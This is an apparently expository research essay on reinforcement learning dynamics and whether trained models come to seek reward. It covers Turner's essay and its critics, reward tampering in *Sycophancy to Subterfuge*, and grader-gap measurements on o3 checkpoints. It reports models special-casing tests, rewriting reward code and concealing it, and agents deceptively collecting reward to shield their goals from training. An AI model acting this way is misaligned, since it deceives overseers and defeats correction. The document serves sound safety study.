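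Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, measured how often a strategy that falls behind recovers. Their toy policy chooses among 300 responses, and two separate sets of these, called modes, are correct. They counted a mode as under-sampled once the policy produced it less than once per group on average. In 832 of 900 runs (92.4%), a mode became under-sampled within 1,000 steps, and only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200. Many of the runs began with one mode larger than the other, so chance alone doesn't explain the 92.4%. In separate runs where the modes began equal, random sampling was enough to make them unequal, and the gap was generally wider with smaller groups.

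Recovery is rare because a strategy must occur to be reinforced. Lochab and colleagues put the threshold probability at roughly one over the group size. A strategy with a probability of 1% appears in fewer than 8% of groups of eight. In the other groups, its score stays the same while those of other successful strategies rise, so its share shrinks.

Something similar may happen in full-sized language models. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a "winner-take-all" effect in RLVR, in which a model's outputs gradually collapsed to reasoning in natural language. That style was also more accurate on the training data from the start, so its higher average reward could explain the collapse just as well as a head start.

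### Hidden reasons

Geodesic extends the model from what an AI system does to why. The system has several *cognitive patterns*, meaning competing drives or motivations, each with a probability. Each pattern also has its own chances of success on the training tasks and elsewhere. Training adjusts only the probabilities of the patterns.

The update has the same form as before if we replace $r_i$ with a pattern's effective reward, which is the average reward of the actions the pattern leads to in training. Two patterns that lead to the same actions on the training tasks have the same effective reward, however much they differ elsewhere, so the update affects them in the same way as two tied strategies.

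Suppose the coding model has a user-minded pattern, which works out what the user needs, and a grader-minded pattern, which works out what the tests will accept. Each passes 90% of the training tasks. In an ineffective third pattern, the model passes 10%. Where there is no grader, suppose the user-minded pattern still succeeds 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Now train two models that differ only in which of the useful patterns has the head start:

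| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| User-minded / grader-minded at the start | 15% / 5% | 5% / 15% |
| Training pass rate at the start | 26% | 26% |
| Training pass rate later on | 84% | 84% |
| User-minded / grader-minded by then | 87% / 6% | 6% / 87% |
| Success where there is no grader | 79% | 15% |

The two training curves are identical at every step because swapping the names of two patterns with equal rewards doesn't change the calculation. A developer therefore couldn't tell model A from model B by watching the pass rate. Rewarding the models on more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only increase the lead of whichever pattern was already ahead in each model.

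Geodesic reports that its three runs, which started with different splits between an aligned and a misaligned pattern, were indistinguishable in training but generalised differently. Only mirror-image splits give exactly the same training curve, though. In the example, a model that started with 10% of each useful pattern would at first improve about 8% more slowly than A or B. The speed of learning therefore depends slightly on how uneven the split is, but not on which pattern is more common.

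The argument depends on the tie being exact. If the grader-minded pattern passed 88% of the training tasks instead of 90%, it would eventually lose, even if it started far ahead. Geodesic raises this possibility for a system that only pretends to be aligned, which might sometimes defect during training and so earn slightly less than an honestly motivated one. But careful thought about the tests could just as well raise the pass rate above 90%. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for that kind of reasoning.

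A real network also might not switch between separate motives. Geodesic suggests a "motivational superposition", in which several drives contribute to the same action and no single one is the reason for it. The table would then describe the relative strengths of the drives within one action, not how often each one determines the action.

### What the toy model leaves out

The likelier strategy's lead grows partly because of the learning rule. Barzdukas and colleagues analyze the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. Each score then rises in proportion to the strategy's reward, with no factor of $p_i$. Two strategies with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio, so the honest fix and special-casing would stay at 3 to 1. If the honest fix had a reward of 0.8 and special-casing had a reward of 1, special-casing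 would gain on the honest fix from the first step. The outcome reward alone therefore doesn't determine whether a head start grows or merely persists.

GRPO's additions pull in different directions. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the late updates: at a pass rate of 97%, a passing attempt has an advantage of 0.03 without the division and about 0.18 with it, so the leading strategy goes on gaining for longer. The KL penalty works the other way. Li and colleagues give the policy that is optimal under it as

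$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Any two passing rollouts have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the optimum keeps whatever ratio the reference model had. In theory, then, the coding model could reach a pass rate near 100% and still make three honest fixes for every special-cased one. But Li and colleagues included a KL penalty in their 900 runs, at $\beta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, and most of the runs lost a mode anyway. With penalties that weak, sampling noise seems to matter more than the location of the optimum.

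The largest omission is probably that a language model has no separate score for each strategy. The same weights produce honest fixes, special-casing and everything else the model writes, so an update that strengthens honest fixes on one task can strengthen or weaken them on many others. A long training run also covers many kinds of task, and a strategy that earns as much reward as another on one kind may earn less on a different kind. Training may also combine existing strategies into new ones. Geodesic lists other parameterisations and multiple tasks among the extensions it would like to see, and says that its toy models "definitely aren't proof" of the same effects in language models. Barzdukas and colleagues found a similar selection among patterns in small language models, but they had trained those patterns into the models beforehand.

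## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, argues against the inference that a model like the coding model wants reward and has become better at getting it because its pass rate has risen. Turner says he accepted this inference himself throughout his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

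In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from the rewards of its attempts, without learning a model of the environment to plan with. The essay does not cover algorithms that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. GRPO belongs to the same family as PPO and REINFORCE, so the essay should apply to the coding model.

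### What Turner claims

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to get pizza, such an agent would take the reward signal over the pizza when it can have only one. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so the agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly.

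He predicts that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else. But he expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, as some people do.

Turner also describes reward as a reinforcement schedule that "chisels" cognition into a network, because reward doesn't work like a utility function. A utility function scores outcomes by how good they are, so two outcomes with the same score are equally good. In training, equal rewards can have unequal effects. The honest fix and special-casing both earned 1, but a single step strengthened the honest fix three times as much. Turner cites reward shaping as the most prominent exception to the usual view that reward measures how good an outcome is, since designers who shape a reward don't regard the extra rewards as good in themselves.

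Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that this is largely a matter of terminology. One can call the reward function an objective and still agree that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations. He's right that the label changes nothing inside the network. But Turner's worry is about how people reason once they have adopted the label, and his examples suggest the worry is justified. He reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reward maximization at an alignment workshop as what trained policies do by default, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. (Turner adds that Bengio later seemed to back down somewhat.)

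In the essay's comments, Richard Ngo proposed distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the policy's target, or the training objective from the learned goal. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like learning algorithms, also preferred a softer prediction, with "won't necessarily" in place of "won't". The softer version follows almost directly from the update rule, but Turner's version needs more premises.

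### The robot and the button

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing the trash, the can and its own arm, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could now press the button itself, which would make it more likely to press it again. Turner questions why it would want to, since its past updates strengthened rules about trash and none about getting updates. He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds much less like something an agent would want.

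Why wouldn't the robot think about reward from the beginning, and have those thoughts strengthened? Turner answered in 2022 by asking why, if the room has blue walls, we wouldn't expect the robot to put trash away for the sake of blue walls.

The original essay went further, arguing that an agent which never thinks about reward before receiving it can't become a reward optimizer, because training would have no such thoughts to strengthen. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the same reasoning seems to rule out GPT-3 ever learning to think about the meaning of words, even though gradient descent builds computations that weren't there before. In November 2022 Turner conceded that his account of reward as reinforcing "antecedent computations" was not true in general, and rewrote the passage. The revised essay describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely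 in certain kinds of situation. It replaces the claim of impossibility with a weaker one about likelihood, that the most direct route to becoming a reward optimizer seems to begin with decisions already made for the sake of reward.

Turner's reason for the judgment was that an agent that earns reward by leaving mazes has to distinguish exits from walls, because it must act differently at each. The agent doesn't have to compute anything about the computer register that stores its reward.

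Wei Dai described how training could lead an agent to seek reward. Suppose the agent can see its reward as one of its inputs. A curious agent notices that the number varies with its behaviour and considers trying to increase it. If it decides not to, a small change to its weights that reversed the decision would raise its expected reward, so training should favour that change. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, replied that a policy gradient can't look ahead like this, because if the agent never samples the answer "yes", no reward ever follows that answer. Matthew Gray countered that a network might contain a weight for how much reward matters in its decisions, and that the gradient should increase that weight. Turner thought this assumed most of what was in dispute, and added that simpler habits might leave very little reward to be gained by increasing the weight.

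A small calculation helps here. Let $p$ be the probability of the rewarded action, and let $c$ be the weight on reward in the agent's decision. If a unit of $c$ adds $s$ to the logit of that action, then

$$\frac{dp}{dc} = s\,p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $0.25s$. Once other habits have brought $p$ to 0.98, it is about $0.02s$, or a thirteenth as much. If the network doesn't represent reward at all, $s$ is zero. The pull does exist wherever thinking about reward helps, as Gray argues, but Turner is right that success by other means weakens it. Turner's defence is therefore better for easy tasks than for hard ones, and a developer who keeps supplying harder tasks keeps $p$ away from 1.

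Pretrained language models are a stronger objection to this premise than any of the comments. Turner had reasoned that a primary goal must form early in training, when a system knows nothing about reward, much as people come to love their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward circuitry. But a language model has already been trained on text about graders, reinforcement learning and reward-seeking AI systems before its first reinforcement learning update. Its reasoning may therefore well refer to its grader in some of the coding model's earliest rollouts, and if those rollouts pass, training strengthens whatever produced them. Turner had noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed models with this prior knowledge, and he withdrew the argument in December 2025 in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

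### Selection for reward and for whatever comes with it

Turner argues that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a system that optimizes for it, so we can't infer that a system seeks high reward just because training selects for high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an organism's genes in its own descendants and its relatives'. Evolution produced animals that want food, sex, status and the safety of their children, rather than animals whose overriding aim is to spread their genes.

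Christiano accepted that people don't effectively optimize genetic fitness but drew a weaker conclusion from this than Turner did. He wrote that people do seem to have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. Turner's later correction also exposes a weakness in the comparison with evolution. Until very recently, no animal had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't connect that concept to a motive, whereas language models have the concept of reward from the beginning. The comparison refutes the claim that selection *must* produce reward optimizers, which is all Turner needs it to do, but it provides little evidence about how probable they are.

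His more specific reply is that selection cannot distinguish reward from anything that always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets reward in training if and only if it reaches a goal. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal. If the goal is also the only red object around, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects.

Christiano objected to the "if and only if", arguing that reward and task completion don't coincide even during ordinary training unless the developer designs the reward with extraordinary care. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, distinguished two cases. If reward and the intended result differ only when an AI system seizes control of its reward, an agent could learn the intended goal and never encounter the exception. But if there are always small differences, thinking about the grader earns the agent slightly more reward on task after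 task. With human raters, a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest.

Suppose that 5% of the coding model's training tasks contain a wrong test, which any correct program fails. A user-minded pattern that writes correct programs 90% of the time gets an average reward of $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$. A grader-minded pattern that satisfies the tests 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, gets 0.90. The two patterns no longer get equal reward, so under exact gradients a head start for the user-minded pattern only delays its disappearance.

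Byrnes replied that reward isn't the only influence on what a network learns. Regularization, which penalizes some solutions regardless of their reward, could favour a pattern that systematically earns slightly less. That is true, and a pattern with a head start can also keep its lead until training ends. These are reasons the user-minded pattern might survive despite selection against it, but Turner had claimed that selection was neutral. Selection isn't neutral when the grader is imperfect, and I don't see a reply in the thread that restores the claim.

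The objection has a limit, though, because wanting to pass the tests is not the same as wanting reward. Consider three policies with equal skill and different goals, and three kinds of training task:

| The policy steers toward | Tests are right | One test is wrong | Task is too hard, but the reward file is writable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working software | Reward | No reward | No reward |
| Passing the tests as given | Reward | Reward | No reward |
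| Reward itself | Reward | Reward | Reward |

Wrong tests lower the reward of the policy whose goal is working software. The other two policies still earn the same reward as each other unless training includes tasks like those in the last column. So when the grader is imperfect, Turner's argument no longer gives a reason to expect the *intended* goal, but it still gives a reason to doubt that the system will value reward itself. This may not reassure a developer, since a model whose only goal is passing tests isn't what the developer wanted either.

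Varied training could break the remaining tie, because a motive to pass unit tests helps only with code, while a motive to find out what the current grader rewards also helps with mazes and sonnets. Turner conceded in 2022 that a broad curriculum might therefore reinforce thinking about reward, but added that it selects just as strongly for agents that simply do each rewarded activity. Whether it does depends again on how well the graders track those activities.

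### Agents that never try everything

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to converge to the policy with the highest expected return. Value iteration, Turner's example, estimates a value for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states. If a state worth 100 is twenty moves away and each move discounts value by a factor of 0.95, then after twenty rounds the present state has a value of about 36 by that route. The agent heads towards the distant state unless another option has a higher value. Turner says that if taking cocaine is extremely rewarding and the cocaine is on the other side of the world, the algorithm sends the agent there to take it.

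Real learners don't have to do this. The proofs assume that the learner has information about every state and action, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that we can't infer anything about real agents from the theorems, including whether they will ever seize their reward.

His point is sound for robots but weaker for software. If a coding model deletes every file in its test environment, the developer can reset the environment and run the next attempt. Oliver Sourbut wrote in the thread that simulations with resets allow nearly as much exploration as the theorems require, and that at least half the purpose of these algorithms is to explore enough. Daniel Filan expected training in a complicated environment to reinforce a general habit of trying new things in case they turn out well. Turner thought experience would narrow this habit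 to trying new things that don't threaten one's present values, just as he is curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime.

Christiano's objection makes much of this irrelevant. If ordinary rollouts already contain small differences between reward and the intended result, training can favour attention to the grader without the model discovering anything exotic. Incomplete exploration protects a system only from rewards it never samples, so it may keep the coding model from overwriting its reward file but can't prevent the model from encountering an incorrect test.

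### Guarding a goal against training

Turner's remaining premise is that an intelligent agent with some other goal would avoid becoming a reward optimizer. The trash robot can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button and stop putting trash away. That would be bad for its current goal, so it doesn't press the button. The same reasoning works for almost any goal, which is why Turner calls this avoidance instrumentally convergent. He thinks this is also why most people who know about addictive drugs don't take them. He advises keeping a young agent away from the button until it can understand how pressing the button would change it.

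In the comments, he gave a version in which training has taught an agent to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. The agent now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. It predicts that eating the blueberry would lead to an update that makes it seek blueberries, so it never enters the maze and training never changes it. Jacob Cannell found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict how an update would affect its values can surely predict the reward too. He would expect a sensible planning agent to go for the blueberry. Turner answered that people recognized vices as self-reinforcing habits long before anyone knew about reward circuitry.

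An agent trained with a policy gradient samples its actions, so merely preferring raspberries isn't enough to protect its goal. Even if it avoids the blueberry in 99 attempts out of 100, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain one, and the update will then make the agent more likely to take the blueberry. To prevent this, the agent must make the choice so rare that it practically never occurs in training. A very capable system that understood its situation might manage that, but one that was only beginning to understand it probably wouldn't.

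An agent that succeeds in protecting its goal from training need not reassure a developer. An agent can also protect its goal by collecting reward on purpose, so that training leaves the goal unchanged. It then behaves like a reward optimizer during training, but only to protect that other goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes this behavior as deception, and van Merwijk cited the description as proof that the paper already treated reward as reinforcement. Byrnes thought an agent might keep a goal by avoiding certain experiences, but was unhappy at the prospect of an agent locking in its values before they are what the programmers want.

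### The several meanings of "reward hacking"

By 2025, language models were frequently cheating on coding tasks, and people began asking Turner whether this proved him wrong. He drafted a post saying it did, but then decided that the question depended on an ambiguous term.

Turner traces the ambiguity to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, whose definition of "reward hacking" covered two different behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce a result that scores well, for instance by hard-coding the answers to unit tests. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. According to Turner's 2025 essay, almost all the reward hacking observed in language models is specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about.

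The term has further meanings. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), it describes a relation between two reward functions, the true one and an imperfect proxy. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises its expected return while lowering the true one:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

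This condition can hold before anyone has trained anything, and it involves no motives. At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) discusses a feedback loop that left several models fixated on creatures, alongside ordinary cheating. It also lists reward hacking rates of 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. These rates are alarming, but they don't identify a motive, because a model that valued reward above everything would ignore such requests, and so would a model with a strong habit of taking shortcuts.

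Turner's distinction is harder to apply than it first appears. One commenter on the 2025 essay recalled a model that was told to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero, which looks like tampering with the reward. Another replied that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function and not part of it, but granted that edge cases exist. The 2022 definition has a similar problem. A coding model that reliably changes correct programs to satisfy wrong tests chooses to get reward without completing the task, so it literally fits that definition of a reward optimizer, though Turner would now call it a specification gamer.

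Some readers doubted that the distinction matters. One pointed out that a finished model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, so a system that optimizes for reward might behave the same in use as one that does not. The reply was that a developer who expected a true reward optimizer would plan quite differently and put far more effort into making the reward function impossible to manipulate. Future systems might also keep learning, and receiving reward, after release.

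### Eight cases or forty-five

Turner's main evidence about tampering is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). The researchers trained a version of the language model Claude on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could rewrite the code that computed its reward. Turner reports that the model rewrote the code in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was clearly broken, and he thinks his essay predicted this result.

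By the paper's own, higher count, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 1 in 730. In seven of these, it also altered the code that might have exposed the change. A comparison model that hadn't been trained on the gaming tasks never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

One in 730 is rare, and a system that valued reward above all else would surely have tampered far more often. To that extent, Turner is right. But results from the comparison model suggest that rewarding milder forms of gaming made Claude somewhat more likely to tamper, even though it wasn't directly trained to. The trials also measured how often tampering occurred before training could reinforce it. At 1 in 730, it would appear in about one in every hundred groups of eight attempts, and if it earned more reward than the other attempts in its group, the training update would make it more common.

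Turner points out that the experiment tests only one form of reward optimization. A system might leave the reward mechanism alone and still choose every action because it expects reward, and he knows of no reliable way to test for that. Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't settle whether it is doing this. If the model writes that it should do something to get higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI systems, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

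### What would count against him

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Models are trained on text that says clever AI systems seek reward, and they might act out that stereotype once they identify themselves as clever AI systems. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritize reward deliberately, perhaps just by telling it to. And since models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, the training can strengthen motives that involve it. He still predicts that no system trained with reinforcement learning will spontaneously become a reward optimizer.

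The 2025 essay turns this into two forecasts with explicit criteria. The basic forecast fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the completed task over the completed task without more reward, in over 70% of cases across diverse tasks.
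- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from training on demonstrations of it.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Unintended ways of completing the task don't count.

The stricter forecast is about whether reinforcement learning alone was responsible for the behaviour. It fails only if such a system appears and at least one further result rules out imitation. Researchers might reproduce the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, show that it persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or credibly trace it to training dynamics.

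These criteria make the prediction testable, but also narrower than the essay it defends. A model that always chose actions by considering what its grader would reward, but never touched the reward mechanism or deceived anyone, would not falsify either forecast. Yet Turner's own account of reward optimization includes choosing actions because they maximize reward. "Deceiving" will also be hard to apply. Special-casing the tests is his standard example of specification gaming, but it could also count as deception because it makes the test results misrepresent what the program can do.

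## When a trained system does aim at reward

Turner limited his essay to training methods that adjust a policy directly, so it doesn't cover systems that search for high reward while they act. Those systems do aim at reward, although identifying which reward takes some care.

### Planning at run time

The simplest example is the value-iteration agent that would travel across the world for cocaine. It consults its value estimates every time it acts, as an agent built to Yann LeCun's proposed architecture would, so changing the estimates changes its next move without any training. The coding model, by contrast, would go on fixing bugs exactly as before if its developer deleted the test script after training.

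DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, is harder to classify. Its neural network estimates how promising a position is. Its search simulates sequences of moves, uses the network to estimate the position where each sequence stops, and uses the results to evaluate the moves available now.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, argues that such a system optimizes reward directly. He points out that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. Turner disagreed because the network learned its estimates in training, and they may track something that used to accompany winning, such as capturing pieces. He would accept Gwern's description only if most of the optimization came from searching on the reward itself.

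Suppose capturing a queen leads to a position the network rates at 0.9, although the opponent can then force checkmate in three moves. AlphaZero takes the queen if its search stops at the capture. A longer search reaches the checkmate, which the rules of chess score as 0, so AlphaZero rejects the capture. Gwern argues that enough search replaces every mistaken estimate in this way. That is true in the limit, but no program can search chess to the end, so how closely AlphaZero's moves follow the reward depends on how far ahead it searches.

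AlphaZero's reward is a result on the board. Its simulated game contains pieces and squares but not the computer that records who won, so no amount of search would lead it to falsify the record. AlphaZero can therefore maximize its reward function without being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

A developer can add a crude search to the coding model by letting it write 16 fixes and submitting the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Suppose 5% of its fixes exploit a flaw in the reward model and so get the top score. On 56% of tasks, at least one of the 16 fixes will be an exploit. The combined system therefore submits exploits about eleven times as often as the language model writes them, whatever the language model aims at.

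### A learner inside the policy

Gwern's larger objection is that even with the methods Turner does cover, the trained network may learn to plan, although the policy gradient that trains it doesn't. Gwern's example, from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a choice between two levers.

An experimenter trains a small network with no inputs to choose between two levers. At first the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing, so the network learns to pull left. The experimenter then stops the training and swaps the rewards. The network keeps pulling left because it has learned a habit, not an aim of getting reward. If training resumes, the network unlearns the habit slowly, and it is no quicker after the next swap.

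The experimenter now uses the same algorithm to train a recurrent network, which has a memory, and feeds it the history of its rewards. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then abruptly switches to the correct one, even though its weights are frozen.

Five failures in a row might be enough to justify switching levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward on 60% of pulls and the bad one on 20%. Failure is then twice as likely on the bad lever, so each failure halves the odds that the network is still on the good one. If it starts 95% sure, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1 after four failures and 0.6 to 1 after five, at which point the other lever is more likely to be the good one. A network that always pulls the same lever averages 0.6 rewards per pull before a swap and 0.2 afterwards. One that tracks the odds soon gets back to about 0.6, so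 the policy gradient strengthens the computations that do the tracking.

The example shows that a trained system can pursue reward even when its training algorithm doesn't. It is still fairly consistent with Turner's account of what training strengthens. His maze-running agent didn't need to compute anything about reward, whereas past rewards are the only evidence the recurrent network has about which lever to pull. The coding model gets one reward, after the rollout ends, so it has no past rewards to learn from during the task. An agent that submits a fix, reads its score and tries again would be much closer to Gwern's case.

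Changing levers doesn't prove that a network is planning, either. Gwern notes that the recurrent network could be replaced by a one-line rule that stays with the current lever while recent rewards add up to enough and otherwise switches. If someone announced that the levers' payoffs had been swapped, a network that had learned to use announcements would change levers immediately, but the rule would switch only after its recent rewards fell too low. Language models can use such announcements in plain English, and their training text contains a great deal about how developers grade them.

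### Why varied tasks might favour thinking about the grader

*Physics of RL*, which appeared in March 2026, contains a toy model of when reinforcement learning would favour reasoning about the grader. It sorts rollouts into those that involve such reasoning, called reward-seeking, and those that don't. The expected reward in one environment, or kind of task, is

$$\bar R = p\,s + (1 - p)\,l$$

where $p$ is the share of reward-seeking rollouts, $s$ is their average reward, and $l$ is the average reward of the rest. The post calls $s$ the reward-seeking skill and $l$ the local skill, because it assumes that the other rollouts rely on habits suited to one environment. The difference $s - l$ is the skill gap.

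The strategies in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* have fixed rewards, but here both skills improve with practice. Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid of an adjustable score, so a policy gradient changes the scores at these rates:

- share of reward-seeking: $p(1-p)(s-l)$
- reward-seeking skill: $a_s\,p\,s(1-s)$
- local skill: $a_l\,(1-p)\,l(1-l)$

The constants $a_s$ and $a_l$ are *learnabilities*, which set how fast each skill improves for a given amount of practice. The model practices a kind of reasoning by using it, so a rare kind gets little practice, and its skill improves in proportion to that practice.

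Suppose the coding model reasons about its grader in 1% of rollouts, with an average reward of 0.6 when it does and 0.3 when it doesn't. With both learnabilities set to 1, the local skill improves about 85 times as fast as the reward-seeking skill. By the time the local skill catches up, reward-seeking has risen only from 1.00% to 1.01% of rollouts. If the local skill had improved a thousand times more slowly, reward-seeking would have reached half of rollouts before the local skill passed about 0.32. Reward-seeking can also become dominant without an initial skill gap if its skill improves fast enough.

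Adding environments changes the outcome if learning transfers between them. Suppose there are 100 environments like this one, and both the habit of thinking about the grader and the skill at it transfer completely, while local skills don't transfer at all. The combined push toward reward-seeking is then 100 times as strong, but each local skill still improves only through practice in its own environment. The share of reward-seeking now passes 50% when the local skills have reached only about 0.47, and reward-seeking goes on to dominate.

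*Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of environments at which this happens the *critical diversity*. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another showed the same pattern, provided that reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

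The result depends heavily on what counts as "local". One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes widely without being reward-seeking. A habit of working out what the user needs would likewise help with both bug fixes and sonnets. If that habit transferred as well as thinking about the grader, adding environments would favour both, and the toy model would give no reason to expect thinking about the grader to win. Another commenter wanted the model to account for the effort of reasoning about reward, since a system that still needs the local skill to do the task might do better to put its effort there.

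The post advises against taking the toy model's details seriously and proposes experiments on small language models, in which researchers would set the skill gap and measure transfer directly. The toy model is most useful for identifying what to measure. For a developer, the important comparison is between how well grader-minded reasoning and user-minded reasoning transfer, and nobody seems to have measured it.

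### Foresight is not the same as tampering

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that the post blurs two distinctions. One is whether a system plans ahead. The other is whether it treats the grading process as part of the world that it could change, or as fixed. His example is an AI system that gets its reward from a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. All four combinations are possible, and all four can end badly:

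| | Treats the grading as fixed | Treats the grading as something to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | Secretly prepares to force the user into endless exercise | Secretly prepares to seize its reward signal and set it to infinity |
| **Doesn't plan ahead** | Puts a little pressure on the user by chance, gets reinforced, and ends up making threats | Alters its reward slightly by chance, gets reinforced, and ends up doing so reliably |

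*Physics of RL* intends a contrast between taking actions that happen to earn reward and thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. A system that thinks about grading could still behave well, for instance by considering what a good grader would reward.

Byrnes is right to distinguish whether a system plans ahead from whether it treats the grading as fixed. A coding model that reasons at length about what the hidden tests probably check, and then writes code to pass them, plans ahead but treats the grading as fixed. AlphaZero does the same with the rules of chess. A developer can deal with such a coding model by writing better tests. If the model might rewrite the test script, better tests won't help, and the developer has to secure the computer that runs them.

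### Opposite beliefs about the same grader

When a grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves like one that pursues the developer's intention. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, presented a way to tell the two apart. They changed a model's beliefs about its grader and measured how far its behaviour shifted to match.

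A model is called reward-seeking here to the extent that it internally represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader will rate highly. The grader may be a reward model in training, an evaluation's scoring program or a monitor that checks the model's behavior in use. A model may be reward-seeking on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, so the definition applies to a model on a particular set of inputs.

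Stating the grader's preference in the prompt may not show whether a model aims at reward. A capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognize the test and choose whatever it thinks the testers hope to see. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a world where some claim is true, and the researchers train the model they are testing to predict this text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model being tested has no examples of that behaviour to copy.

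Changing one belief at a time was not enough. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required a particular coding style. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed the law and adopted the style. A model that learns what its grader likes might likewise infer that users want the same thing.

To prevent that inference, the researchers set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Each party's preference takes up about 4,600 documents, and the researchers matched the amount of text on the two sides. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the difference between the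 copies the *grader gap*:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing party. If the first copy uses comprehensions on 80% of tasks and the second on 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. For averages across tasks, the researchers first convert each rate $r$ to log-odds, $\log \frac{r}{1-r}$, because raw rates have little room to shift when the model almost always or almost never uses a feature.

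### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All came from a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The features were three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional European law. To cover six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, the researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint.

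Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so the late checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority the documents described. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises.

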